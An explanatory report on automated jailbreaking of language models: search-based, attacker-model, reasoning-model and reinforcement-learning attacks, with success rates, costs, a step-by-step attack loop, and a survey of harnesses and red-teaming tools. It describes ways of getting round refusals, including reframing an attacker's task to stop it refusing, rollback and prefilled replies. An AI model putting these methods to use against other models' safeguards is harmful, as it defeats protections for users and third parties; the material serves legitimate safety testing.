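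Genetic search keeps a population of candidate strings. The program scores them all, discards the worst, and makes new ones by combining parts of the survivors and changing a few tokens at random. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes one such attack, by Lapid and colleagues, as a black-box version of GCG because it also searches for universal prompts but uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

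The crudest search is to ask again. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may work later, especially if a script varies the spelling or phrasing each time. If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 87% of the time. But some real requests nearly always fail, and others are easy. Hofer and colleagues ran two versions of one attack on GPT-5, with average success rates of 4.5% and 4.7% of trials. When they counted a task as broken if any of four separate runs worked, one version broke about 14% of the tasks and the other 30%. Testers have to measure the share of tasks broken over repeated runs, because they can't calculate it from the average success rate.

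### Attacker models that revise their prompts

PAIR, from Chao and colleagues, replaces the token search with a language model that writes whole prompts. This attacker model receives the goal and some advice on strategy, then writes a prompt. The target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. Only the attacker has access to earlier rounds. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, which is the main difference from Crescendo.

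With the open model Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of 100 requests, Gemini Pro on 73% and GPT-4 on 48%, but Llama 2 on 4% and Claude 2 on none. The role-play strategy accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna.

Chao and colleagues report that PAIR needed an average of 10 queries on Vicuna and 56 on Llama 2, but these averages count only the requests that succeeded. Each failed request used the full allowance of 90 queries. With failures included, PAIR made almost 8,900 queries to Llama 2 for four jailbreaks, or about 2,200 per jailbreak.

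It is also unclear how much PAIR gains from revising its prompts. It runs 30 conversations in parallel, each at most three prompts long, because most successes came on the first or second prompt and longer conversations added little. Much of its strength therefore seems to come from trying many different opening prompts.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) built on this with TAP. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards those that have drifted off the subject, the target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers. Only the best prompts go on to the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which adds a range of personas to the method, describes TAP as a beam search, meaning a search that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

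TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP with each part removed in turn. When the attacker wrote only one variation per round, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method, but the number of queries nearly doubled.

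Both methods need an attacker model that is capable and does not refuse the task. GPT-3.5 did worse as PAIR's attacker than the smaller Mixtral (69% against 88% on Vicuna), probably in part because of GPT-3.5's safety training. Hofer and colleagues had the same problem when they adapted TAP to prompt injection. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, 37% of unsuccessful searches ended with an empty prompt because the model had refused, and some of its other prompts told the target that they were malicious. Presenting the work as a defensive security assessment and penalising refusals cut the empty prompts to 2%. The attacker's capability mattered most when one attack had to work on many tasks. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 raised the success rate of such attacks on Qwen3-4B from 10.7% to 45.2%.

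The judge guides the search, so its errors are another weakness. On Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues' judge was right only 52% of the time when it predicted success, so a search that stops at the first predicted success will often end with a failed attack.

### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP both run the attacker inside a fixed procedure. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested attackers without one. They gave a single set of instructions to four reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer, and let them hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets, using 70 harmful requests. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 was meant only for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

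The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top-scoring reply at least once, from any pairing of attacker and target, on any turn. Each request had 360 chances, with ten turns for each of 36 pairings. Only 2.3% to 7.9% of individual replies got the top score, depending on the subject.

Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%. Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%, because it kept revealing its plan or losing track of its role as the attacker. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 complied with 90% of the requests for at least one attacker, GPT-4o with 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet with 3%.

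Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack. They tested DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason in this way, as the attacker on a subset of the requests, and only four of 900 replies got the top score. This suggests that reasoning matters, but the evidence comes from one model, and the results for Qwen3 235B show that reasoning isn't sufficient. PAIR also worked with attackers that did no hidden reasoning, though on older targets and with more scaffolding.

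They also describe the method as open to non-experts, but the evidence for this is mixed. The attack itself took no programming skill. However, the researchers had refined the instructions through extensive testing and included persuasive strategies and advice on handling refusals. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear to work. They have not published the full instructions. The attackers mostly used strategies from the instructions, such as flattery and educational framing. A simple defence also helped a good deal. When the researchers attached a fixed safety reminder to every message that the target received, DeepSeek-R1 got a top score with only five of 900 prompts. They did not test how the reminder affected harmless conversations.

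### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker model can also learn from its results through reinforcement learning. It writes a batch of prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored higher. The target and judge stay fixed.

The difficulty is getting started. If a well-defended target refuses all 64 prompts in a batch, every score is zero and the training has nothing to prefer. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, compare two remedies. The older one, the propensity bound, takes answers from a modified target that complies more readily and adjusts the reward for how likely the original would have been to give them. Their own remedy is a curriculum. They train the target on compliant answers until it hardly ever refuses,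 and record the change in its weights, ΔW. The attacker then practises on a series of targets with weights

W = W₀ + α × ΔW

where W₀ is the original model. At α = 1 the target rarely refuses, and at α = 0 it is the original again. Whenever the attacker's average score passes a threshold, α goes down a step.

Burzyński and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B as the attacker, a much smaller model than its targets, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B. For the first experiment, they picked requests on which thousands of earlier attempts had failed, and trained a separate attacker for each request. The curriculum did best in all 12 combinations of request and target, but its average success per prompt ranged from under 1% to 61%, and some training runs found no successful jailbreak. Training directly against the original target worked in only one combination.

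The results changed when one attacker trained on eight requests together and then faced 39 new ones. This time the propensity bound did best.

| Success per prompt on new requests | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct training | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

Direct training did well on GPT-OSS-120B, perhaps because the easier requests in the mix gave the attacker something to learn from. This result matters for closed models because direct training needs only the target's replies, while both remedies need its weights. Even very small attackers can apparently learn this way. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) reports that some attackers with a billion parameters have jailbroken much larger models.

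### What each method costs and what software it needs

The methods differ greatly in the time and hardware they need. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR took 34 seconds and cost about three US cents to jailbreak Vicuna, using an ordinary processor and calls to hosted models. GCG took 1.8 hours per request on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and used 72 gigabytes of its memory.

| Method | Access to the target | Use of the target | Main computing cost | Result |
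| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | Weights and gradients | About 256,000 evaluations per request | Hours on a large graphics processor | Mostly gibberish |
| Random token search | Probabilities of the target's words | About 205,000 evaluations in Hofer and colleagues' test | Like GCG, without the gradients | Mostly gibberish |
| Repeated sampling | Replies only | As many as the tester will pay for | Calls to the target and judge | As readable as the original prompt |
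| PAIR | Replies only | At most 90 queries per request | Calls to three models | Readable |
| TAP | Replies only | About 29 queries on GPT-4 | Calls to three models | Readable |
| Reasoning attacker | Replies only | Ten messages per conversation | Calls to a reasoning model | Readable |
| Trained attacker | Replies only, or weights for the two remedies | 64 or more prompts per training step, then one per try | A training run | Readable |

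Per-request figures understate the efficiency of methods that produce something reusable. A universal suffix or a trained attacker takes a lot of computation to produce, but then needs only one query for each new request. Even so, Hofer and colleagues needed about 22 hours for each universal GCG run, compared with 2.4 hours for the TAP equivalent, which also worked better.

These methods also need different software. GCG code has to load the model, compute gradients with respect to the input tokens, and format conversations exactly as the model expects. It also has to tokenise exactly as the target does, since a string found as one sequence of tokens may split differently when sent as text. Hofer and colleagues discard any candidate whose tokens change in this way. They also had to write a new component for their test framework, because the original could only call hosted models and had no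 access to gradients. Training an attacker requires a reinforcement-learning library, with the target and judge running throughout.

PAIR and TAP need much less: a way to call three models, support for many parallel calls and retries, and a parser for the attacker's output, which PAIR requires in a fixed format. Mehrotra and colleagues report that TAP takes only a few more lines of code than PAIR. Black-box attacks can still run into compatibility problems. Hofer and colleagues excluded Gemma 3 4B from their TAP tests because they could find no software for serving it that had a suitable conversation template with tool support.

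## What does an evaluation harness provide, and what must a jailbreak tester add?

Most of the attacks described so far need the same routine software to call models, run many requests at once, score the replies and keep records. An evaluation harness provides this, so the tester only has to supply the requests and the attack. Fixed transformations such as Base64 are easy to add, but an attack that reacts to the target's replies takes much more work because harnesses are designed mainly for working through a list of questions.

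### The parts of a harness

Inspect is an open-source harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Its documentation describes an evaluation as a task with three parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset supplies samples, each with an input and usually a "target", here meaning the ideal answer or marking guidance, not the model under test. The solver produces an answer to each sample. It can be a single model call, a chain of steps, or an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer marks the answer by comparing text, asking a model or running the tester's own code.

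Inspect also has adapters that translate requests into each model provider's format. They cover more than 20 providers and locally run models, so a tester can switch targets by changing one setting. If the target is an agent that runs code, Inspect can confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the tester's own systems. Inspect logs every conversation and includes a viewer for reading them.

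All this takes a long time to build. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own framework, because copying some of Inspect's features would have taken months.

| Part | What Inspect supplies | What a jailbreak tester adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | Loaders for common file formats | Requests that the target should refuse |
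| Solver | Single calls, chains of steps and agents | The attack |
| Scorer | Text matching and grading by a model | A definition of success and a suitable judge |
| Model adapter | Connections to hosted and local models | The system prompt and any filters under test |
| Sandbox | Isolation for code that an agent runs | Realistic tools for the agent to misuse |
| Log | A record of each conversation | A count of attempts |

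Inspect's standard scorer for checking facts with a model uses the model under test as the grader unless the tester names another. A jailbreak tester who overlooks this default would be relying on the target to judge whether it had been jailbroken.

### A harness for fixed questions

The lm-evaluation-harness, or lm-eval, from the research group EleutherAI is more specialised. *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) includes more than 60 academic benchmarks, and researchers have used the harness in hundreds of papers. Its prompts are public so that everyone can ask a model the same questions in the same words and compare results between papers, whereas a jailbreak tester needs to vary the wording.

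*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a paper about lm-eval's design, describes three core types of request to a model. The first measures how probable a given output is after a given input, which is enough to mark a multiple-choice question without generating text. The second measures how well the model predicts a whole text, and the third has the model generate an answer. Most jailbreak tests need the third, because the judge has to read what the model wrote.

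The first type is close to what GCG needs, since GCG's loss is the negative log-probability of a chosen opening. In principle, lm-eval could score candidate suffixes this way. But it treats a model and its tokeniser as a single system, whereas GCG code has to control the tokens exactly. GCG also needs gradients, which a probability request doesn't return. A tester would have to bypass the standard interface to run GCG, so the harness wouldn't save much work.

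### Adding a fixed list of prompts

A fixed transformation is easy to add to either harness. The tester can apply it beforehand and save the new prompts as a dataset, which makes sense when a person or another model has to rewrite each request. Simple conversions can be done during the run instead.

For example, StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark available for Inspect, has 324 requests that a safe model should refuse. The tester runs them first unaltered to get a baseline, then again with a jailbreak method. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT* page lists one ready-made method, AIM, a role-play prompt from 2023. The tester can also supply a function that takes a request and returns a modified prompt. This function is the transformation from P to P′ in Chouldechova and colleagues' definition of an attack.

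A model then marks each reply for refusal (1 if the target refused, 0 if it didn't), and from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) ÷ 2

A refusal scores 0. A reply that gets 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores 3. The average over all requests therefore measures how useful the replies were. To report an attack success rate (ASR), the tester must still choose the score at which a reply counts as a jailbreak.

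### Adding an attack that reacts to replies

PAIR and Crescendo can't run from a fixed list. In Inspect, the natural place for such an attack is a custom solver. The documentation has a harmless example in which the model may ask for a hint when it has to name a capital city. The solver reads the reply, adds the hint to the conversation if the model asked for one, and calls the model again. A jailbreak solver would extend this:

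1. Take a request from the dataset and have an attacker model write a prompt for it.
2. Send the prompt to the target.
3. Ask a judge whether the reply is a jailbreak.
4. If it is, or if the attempts have run out, stop and pass the conversation to the scorer.
5. Otherwise, give the attacker the reply and the judge's score, and have it write another prompt.
6. Add that prompt to the same conversation, as Crescendo does, or start a new one, as PAIR does, and go back to step 2.

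A competent programmer can write this loop, since a solver can contain almost any code. But the harness is designed for each sample to go once from input to answer to score, and the loop differs from that in several ways.

An evaluation harness normally scores a sample at the end, but the attack loop needs a judge at every step. If the same judge also gives the final score, any mistake in the attack's favour both stops the search and counts as a success. Each sample produces one score whether it took one call to the target or 90, so the tester has to record the number of attempts separately. Inspect can repeat a whole dataset, which suits repeated sampling, but the repeats don't use the results of earlier ones.

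The tester must also write code that copies and restores conversation histories. Inspect's solver normally carries one history for each sample, but Crescendo needs to go back to the point before a refusal, and TAP keeps several branches open. Attacks that learn from many requests together, such as a universal suffix or a trained attacker, are the hardest to fit into a harness. They need a training stage before the evaluation begins, and a harness that treats samples as independent has no obvious place for one.

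Yee (2025), in a catalogue of tools for CSET, described Inspect as a linear evaluation over a predefined dataset. Yee noted that its multi-turn features were meant for testing agents and looked "a little clunky for red-teaming". Agent evaluations and jailbreaks can both run as loops, but the model under test controls an agent evaluation by choosing tools and deciding when to finish, whereas the attacker controls a jailbreak conversation and the target only replies.

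Inspect has since added two features that could make adaptive attacks easier to write, though the tester still has to supply the attack. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) for October, a program can now add samples during a run, and outside code can rewrite an agent's conversation between turns.

### What comes with Inspect today

Most ready-made tests for Inspect are in a companion collection called Inspect Evals. A June 2026 copy of the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* list has 21 entries under "Safeguards", but few of them test jailbreaks. Some don't involve attacks at all, such as a test for stereotypes and one for whether an agent considers animal welfare when buying tickets.

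StrongREJECT is the clearest jailbreak test, and it appears in the list twice, in different forms. FORTRESS has 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, with four to seven yes-or-no questions for marking each reply. AgentHarm has 176 samples that ask an agent to do something malicious, such as commit fraud. The b3 benchmark covers both attempts to get around content policies and several kinds of attack on agents. AgentDojo and CodeIPI test prompt injection. XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, but the list puts it under "Knowledge".

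The Safeguards category lacks HarmBench and JailbreakBench, the two standard jailbreak benchmarks from 2024, as well as implementations of GCG, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* list also reflects much more work on running agents safely inside Inspect than on attacking models with it, with eight packages for sandboxes and no dedicated library of jailbreak attacks.

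Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains Inspect Evals. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) release page, the project accepts code only from people approved in advance. Anyone else who wants to contribute one of the missing attacks can list it as an evaluation in a register that points to their own code. This should make the central collection easier to maintain, but outside contributors have to keep their own attacks working.

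### What CSET found in other tools

If harnesses don't supply the attacks, a tester has to find them elsewhere. CSET's survey of 23 resources is a useful guide, but it isn't a representative sample. CSET found the resources through people in the red-teaming community, so it could easily have missed tools that those people didn't use. Eighteen of the resources could run tests on a model directly. The other five only helped testers, for instance by generating prompts.

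The total also overstates how many tools suit jailbreak testing. Yee's catalogue, last updated in August 2025, labels only ten of its 24 entries as red-teaming tools. Another eight are for general evaluation, including toolkits for measuring bias or explaining a model's decisions, and six only assist the tester. Of the ten red-teaming tools, four concentrate on prompt injection and one, CleverHans, seems to be mainly for attacking classifiers. That leaves five: garak, PyRIT, promptfoo, Giskard and FuzzyAI. Some of the prompt injection tools may also run jailbreaks, since people use the term loosely, but five is a better starting estimate than 23. The catalogue listed only two of the five, PyRIT and FuzzyAI, as supporting multi-turn attacks by an AI adversary.

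CSET does not say how many of the tools lack an active developer, or which ones. Having no active developer is a worse problem for benchmark-style tools, which use fixed sets of prompts, than for harnesses. An unmaintained scanner keeps running old attacks and may give false reassurance. With a harness, the tester supplies the attacks and can keep them current, but has to do the work of updating them.

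CSET found that the tools lacked support for human scoring, and it found no information in their documentation about how reliable their AI judges were. A team that wants people to score replies has to export the logs and organise the scoring itself. This is manageable for a few hundred replies but hard during an adaptive attack, where the program needs a score before it can write the next prompt.

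CSET also points out that testers who can't code depend on the features a tool's developers built in. A team of such testers gets little benefit from Inspect's flexibility.

### Petri

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed over to Meridian Labs, adds a reactive loop to Inspect. It uses three models: an auditor that runs the conversation, a target that replies, and a judge that scores the transcript. The tester writes a short scenario description, called a seed. The auditor uses the seed to invent a user, write a system prompt and decide what to say at each turn. The auditor can also simulate tools and make up their results. When the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back, which removes the failed exchange from the target's view.

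Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation lists more than 170 built-in seeds, conversations of up to 30 turns, and 38 dimensions that the judge scores from 1 to 10. Petri can also let the auditor write the start of the target's reply, the technique Qi and colleagues used to get past refusals. This option is off by default because many leading models no longer support it.

Petri handles much of the engineering, but its developers built it to test for a wider range of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Its first trial ran 111 seeds on 14 models, and Anthropic reported that it brought out several problems, including cooperation with human misuse. A jailbreak tester would need to write seeds about prohibited requests and add a scoring dimension for whether the target gave real help.

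The attack method is a harder problem. Testers could describe Crescendo in the extra instructions and reference material that Petri's auditor accepts, but the auditor would then improvise its own version, and two runs might differ in important ways. Improvisation is fine for exploring a model's weaknesses but poor for measuring how well a particular published attack works.

### AJAR

*AJAR*, by Yipu Dou and Wang Yang of Southeast University in China, is designed to keep the published method intact while using Petri's control over the conversation. It makes each attack a separate service that the auditor can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. For example, the Crescendo service has functions to set up the attack, write the next question and evaluate the reply. The auditor decides whether to keep the exchange or roll it back. Developers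 can add new attacks that follow the same division of labour without rebuilding the whole loop.

Dou and Yang tested three multi-turn attacks on 200 requests from HarmBench. Besides Crescendo, they used ActorAttack, which builds its questions around a series of characters, and X-Teaming, which plans a conversation and refines each prompt before sending it. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and the auditor was DeepSeek V3.2. Each attack had up to seven turns, with three retries per turn.

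| Attack | Earlier implementation | AJAR | AJAR with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-Teaming | 65.0% | 76.0% | 55.5% |
| ActorAttack | 46.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| Crescendo | 87.5% | 91.0% | 78.0% |

The rows aren't comparable with each other, because Crescendo was judged with a different prompt. In the X-Teaming row, AJAR succeeded on 47 requests where the original code failed, and the original succeeded on 25 where AJAR failed. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split this uneven about 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. This is weaker evidence than the paper's figure of under 0.1%. AJAR's gain over PyRIT's version of Crescendo is much less certain, because chance would produce a split as uneven as the 22 to 15 seen there about 30% of the time.

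Dou and Yang attribute the X-Teaming gain largely to rollback, which came before success in 36 of the 47 cases. This is plausible, since a refusal left in the conversation may make further refusals more likely. But they don't report a run with rollback switched off. An auditor that rolls back often will have done so before many of its successes, even if rollback didn't help.

The last column shows results when the target has access to tools, as an agent would. Crescendo fell by 13 percentage points and X-Teaming by 20.5, both too much to attribute to chance. ActorAttack rose by 5 points, but it gained 42 requests and lost 32, so the rise could easily be chance. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming rely on. Tools may also distract a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B, in which case the drop might not appear on a stronger agent.

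For a tester, the changes in individual requests matter more than the averages. With X-Teaming, adding tools reversed the outcome for 87 of the 200 requests, 23 of which failed without tools and succeeded with them. Some of these outcomes would probably have changed on a second run under the same conditions, but Dou and Yang don't report repeat runs that would show how many. Still, a company that tests its model only as a chatbot should not assume that the same requests will be safe once the model has tools.

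## Which jailbreak tools are maintained, and by whom?

Five of the tools in Yee's 2025 catalogue looked suitable for jailbreak testing: garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo, Giskard and FuzzyAI. Developers are still working on all of them except FuzzyAI. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares tools using dates from GitHub, where these projects keep their code. As of 9 November 2026, nobody had changed FuzzyAI since February, while the latest changes to the other four were at most three days old.

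A label such as "active" can go out of date within a year. The date of a tool's last code change is more useful because anyone can check it again. Promptfoo's *Top Open Source AI Red-Teaming and Fuzzing Tools in 2025* labelled all five tools in its comparison table "active", including FuzzyAI and a prompt injection scanner called promptmap. By November 2026, promptmap's code had not changed for eleven months, and FuzzyAI's had not changed for nine.

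### Six things to check

A tester can judge most of a tool's upkeep from public pages:

- **Latest release.** Is there a numbered version from the past six months?
- **Latest commit.** Has anyone saved a change to the code in the past three months?
- **Automated tests.** Does the project run tests that would show whether a change has broken something?
- **Issues.** Do the maintainers answer recent bug reports?
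- **Current interfaces.** Can the tool reach a model released this year without new code?
- **New attacks.** Have the developers added any in the past year?

The time limits are a judgement call. Releases usually matter more than commits, since most people install the latest release and a commit may only correct a spelling mistake. A tool with recent releases and commits may still have old attacks, so the last check is separate.

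The table gives the results of these checks for six jailbreak tools and for Inspect, the general harness. Agent Security Index read the dates from GitHub on 9 November.

| Tool and owner | Latest release | Latest commit | Other signs of upkeep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| garak (NVIDIA) | 0.17.1, 16 October 2026; now 0.18.0 | 6 November 2026 | Tests on Linux, Windows and macOS; more than 190 probes |
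| PyRIT (Microsoft) | 1.1.0, 4 September 2026; now 1.2.1 | 9 November 2026 | Full tests before regular releases; new attacks in July 2026 |
| Promptfoo (OpenAI) | 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 | New attacks and model connections in December 2025 and January 2026 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 4.6.9, 5 November 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Also scans agents' tools and AI infrastructure |
| DeepTeam (Confident AI) | 1.0.9, 12 November 2025 | 23 October 2026 | A year of code changes with no new release |
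| FuzzyAI (CyberArk) | None | 6 February 2026 | Connections to the main model providers as of 2025 |
| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | 0.3.288, 7 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Adapters for more than 20 providers |

garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo do well on every check for which there is good evidence. DeepTeam is a borderline case. Its developers are still changing the code, but someone who installs the latest GitHub release gets a version that is a year old. FuzzyAI fails on both dates. It may still run, but a tester who finds a fault will probably have to fix it.

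AI-Infra-Guard has an excellent update record, but this is weaker evidence of maintained jailbreak tests than it is for the other tools. AI-Infra-Guard also looks for known security flaws in AI software and in the add-ons that agents use, so a new release may contain nothing for a jailbreak tester. Agent Security Index warns against putting its web interface on the public internet because it has no login.

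The evidence is weakest on whether maintainers respond to bug reports. According to NVIDIA's *garak* site, its developers actively respond to issues, and according to a 2024 paper on Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the team had addressed every issue raised by then. Both are the projects' own accounts, and the PyRIT one is more than two years old. A tester can get better evidence by checking the ten most recent bug reports for replies.

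### garak: probes and detectors

garak comes closest to a ready-made test. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares it to nmap, a program that security staff use to scan computer networks. garak has three main kinds of plugin. A generator, despite its name, is the connection to the target, which can be a local model, a hosted one or a whole application. A probe sends prompts that might cause a particular failure, and a detector checks the replies for that failure. Optional plugins called buffs alter the prompts on the way, for instance by encoding, paraphrasing or translating them.

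A run goes like this:

1. The tester names a target and, if they wish, particular probes.
2. garak loads a probe and looks up which detectors go with it.
3. It sends each of the probe's prompts to the target, five times by default.
4. The detectors mark every reply.
5. garak prints a failure rate for each combination of probe and detector, then moves on to the next probe.

It saves the whole run in one log and lists the replies that revealed a weakness in another.

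garak's failure rate is the share of replies that fail, so it differs from the attack success rate (ASR) as most researchers use the term. Suppose a probe has 100 prompts, each with a different request, and garak sends each prompt five times. If 40 of the 500 replies fail, garak reports 8%. Those 40 could come from eight prompts that worked all five times or from 40 prompts that worked once each, so the share of requests that succeeded at least once could be anywhere from 8% to 40%. The tester needs the log to find the exact figure. An older version of garak sent each prompt ten times, which gave each request more chances to succeed.

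Some garak probes send stored text, such as old role-play prompts, and others, such as TAP, adapt to the target. The tester can start both kinds in the same way. Garak runs only its "active" probes unless the tester asks for others, so anyone who wants a particular attack may need to check the list of probes first.

Developers can add an attack to garak by writing a new probe, without having to write code for model connections, logging or reports. garak includes two dummy targets, one that returns nothing and one that repeats the prompt, so developers can check that the probe runs before paying to use a real model.

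Garak's collection of attacks has grown. Promptfoo's 2025 comparison credited it with about 100 attack vectors, and NVIDIA now counts more than 190 probes, though the two may not have counted in the same way. The current version includes multi-turn attacks and a probe for agents, neither of which NVIDIA listed in an older guide. It also keeps the old attacks. One example in the guide tests whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, is vulnerable to version 11 of the DAN prompt. Old prompts are mainly useful for catching a weakness that has come back.

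### PyRIT: attacks from interchangeable parts

Microsoft's AI Red Team built PyRIT for people who script their own attacks in Python. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page now offers a command-line scanner and a graphical interface as well. Microsoft divides the toolkit into parts that a tester can swap:

- A dataset supplies requests and jailbreak templates.
- A converter changes a prompt, for example into Base64.
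- A target receives the prompt.
- A scorer judges the reply.
- An attack coordinates the other parts.
- A memory database keeps the conversations and scores.

A tester can stack several converters, for example to rephrase a request and then encode the result. *PyRIT* (Cankurt, 2026) lists converters for Base64, ROT13 (a simple letter-substitution cipher) and lookalike characters, and others that turn text into images or sound. The target can also be something other than a model, such as a storage account. To test prompt injection, PyRIT can put a document there and then check how a model responds when it reads the document.

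PyRIT's multi-turn attacks save testers the most work because they supply the loop of attacker, target and judge that Inspect users would have to write themselves. According to Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* guide, PyRIT's version of Crescendo also backtracks after a refusal. Other attacks need no attacker model. One sends a fixed series of messages, and another asks for the answer in pieces so that no single message looks unsafe.

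Microsoft's guide recommends an attacker model without content moderation, since an ordinary one may refuse to write the prompts, as GPT-5-mini did for Hofer and colleagues. Testers outside a large company may have trouble getting such a model that is also capable. In one of the guide's code samples, the target also serves as the scorer. This keeps the sample short, but in a real test, testers should use a separate judge because the choice of scorer affects the results.

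The newer scanner packages these parts as "scenarios", each with its own attacks, dataset and scoring. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* guide lists scenarios for jailbreaks, cyber misuse and scams, among others, as well as a set of encoding tests from garak. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, version 1.0.0 added more of garak's techniques in July 2026. So an attack written for one maintained tool may remain available in another, even if its original author stops working on it.

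PyRIT also has the best-documented upkeep of the three. Before a regular release, Microsoft's *Release process* requires the maintainers to confirm that all automated tests pass, including tests that protect other Microsoft products built on PyRIT. They then install the finished package on a clean system and run by hand the few examples that the automated tests skip. They can release an urgent security fix on its own.

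Frequent releases may require users to update their own scripts. Microsoft usually keeps an outdated feature for two minor versions before removing it. Version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July and 1.1.0 on 4 September, and the tool has already reached 1.2.1, so two minor versions can pass within months. garak has also renamed its option for choosing a target from "model_type" to "target_type". A team that wants to compare this year's results with last year's should record which version it used and keep a copy.

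### Promptfoo: testing at every software release

Promptfoo suits software teams that want to test an application whenever they change it. The tester specifies the target, plugins and strategies in a configuration file. Plugins generate test cases for particular problems, such as whether an assistant reveals private data. Strategies determine how to deliver those cases, for example in another language or over a long conversation. A grader then marks the replies.

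This separation lets a team reuse its own rules. A bank could write a policy against disclosing internal information and have Promptfoo generate requests designed to break it. Ten plugins with five cases each would produce 50 plain test cases, and applying four strategies to those would produce up to 200 altered ones. In January 2026, Promptfoo added a way to limit the number of cases for each strategy.

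Teams can run these tests as part of continuous integration, the automatic checks that run when developers change software. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a risk score from 0 to 10, based on how severe and likely each problem is. A team can block a release when the score is too high. This catches a common accident, in which someone edits a system prompt for an unrelated reason and weakens the model's refusals.

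Promptfoo advertises attacks that an AI writes for each application, and such attacks can make results harder to compare over time. If the tool writes new attacks for each run, the score may improve because the latest attacks were weaker. A team can check whether a fix worked by saving the test cases and running the same ones again, though conversations that adapt to the target will still vary. Promptfoo can re-grade old results under new marking rules without contacting the target again, so a team can separate a change in the rules from a change in the model's behaviour.

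Promptfoo's release notes show steady maintenance from July 2025 to January 2026. Promptfoo added support for Claude Opus 4.5 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, each in the month the model came out. In October it introduced jailbreak:meta, a strategy in which several AI agents write a single-message attack, and in November it added Hydra, a multi-turn attack that adapts to the target. Promptfoo describes jailbreak:meta as "up to 50% more effective than some multi-turn attacks", but doesn't name those attacks or the target in the notes, so the figure is of little use for choosing a strategy.

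### Which published attacks are missing?

No tool includes every known attack. Microsoft acknowledges in its contributor guide that researchers have described hundreds, and invites people to add them. The table covers the better-known ones. The last column lists attacks that don't appear in a project's main guides or release notes. They may still be in its full catalogue, so a tester should search that too, particularly garak's.

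| Tool | Attacks it includes | Well-known attacks missing from its main lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| garak | Role-play such as DAN, encodings, TAP, GOAT, AutoDAN | Crescendo, many-shot |
| PyRIT | Role-play, encodings, many-shot, Crescendo, PAIR, TAP, GCG | GOAT, AutoDAN |
| Promptfoo | Translation, Crescendo, step-by-step refinement, tree search | Many-shot, AutoDAN |

GOAT is a multi-turn attack in which the attacker model picks from seven techniques at each turn. AutoDAN uses genetic search to find readable jailbreak prompts, and it was added to garak, according to Safety CLI's copy of garak's change log. garak also has a multi-turn attack called FITD ("foot in the door"), which escalates gradually much as Crescendo does. The filenames in Promptfoo's code suggest that it includes versions of PAIR and TAP, but its developers call them "iterative" and "iterative tree", and they may not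 match the published methods exactly.

Microsoft named PAIR among PyRIT's attacks in an earlier guide, but the current list of multi-turn attacks includes TAP and not PAIR. This makes little practical difference because TAP without branching or pruning is close to PAIR, but it could confuse someone who wants to repeat an older test.

GCG differs from the other attacks in the access and hardware it needs. An outside contributor added it to PyRIT, and the older garak guide lists a probe that attaches an adversarial suffix to a prompt. If a tool lists "GCG" as a feature, testers should check whether it searches for new suffixes or only sends stored ones, which developers can block.

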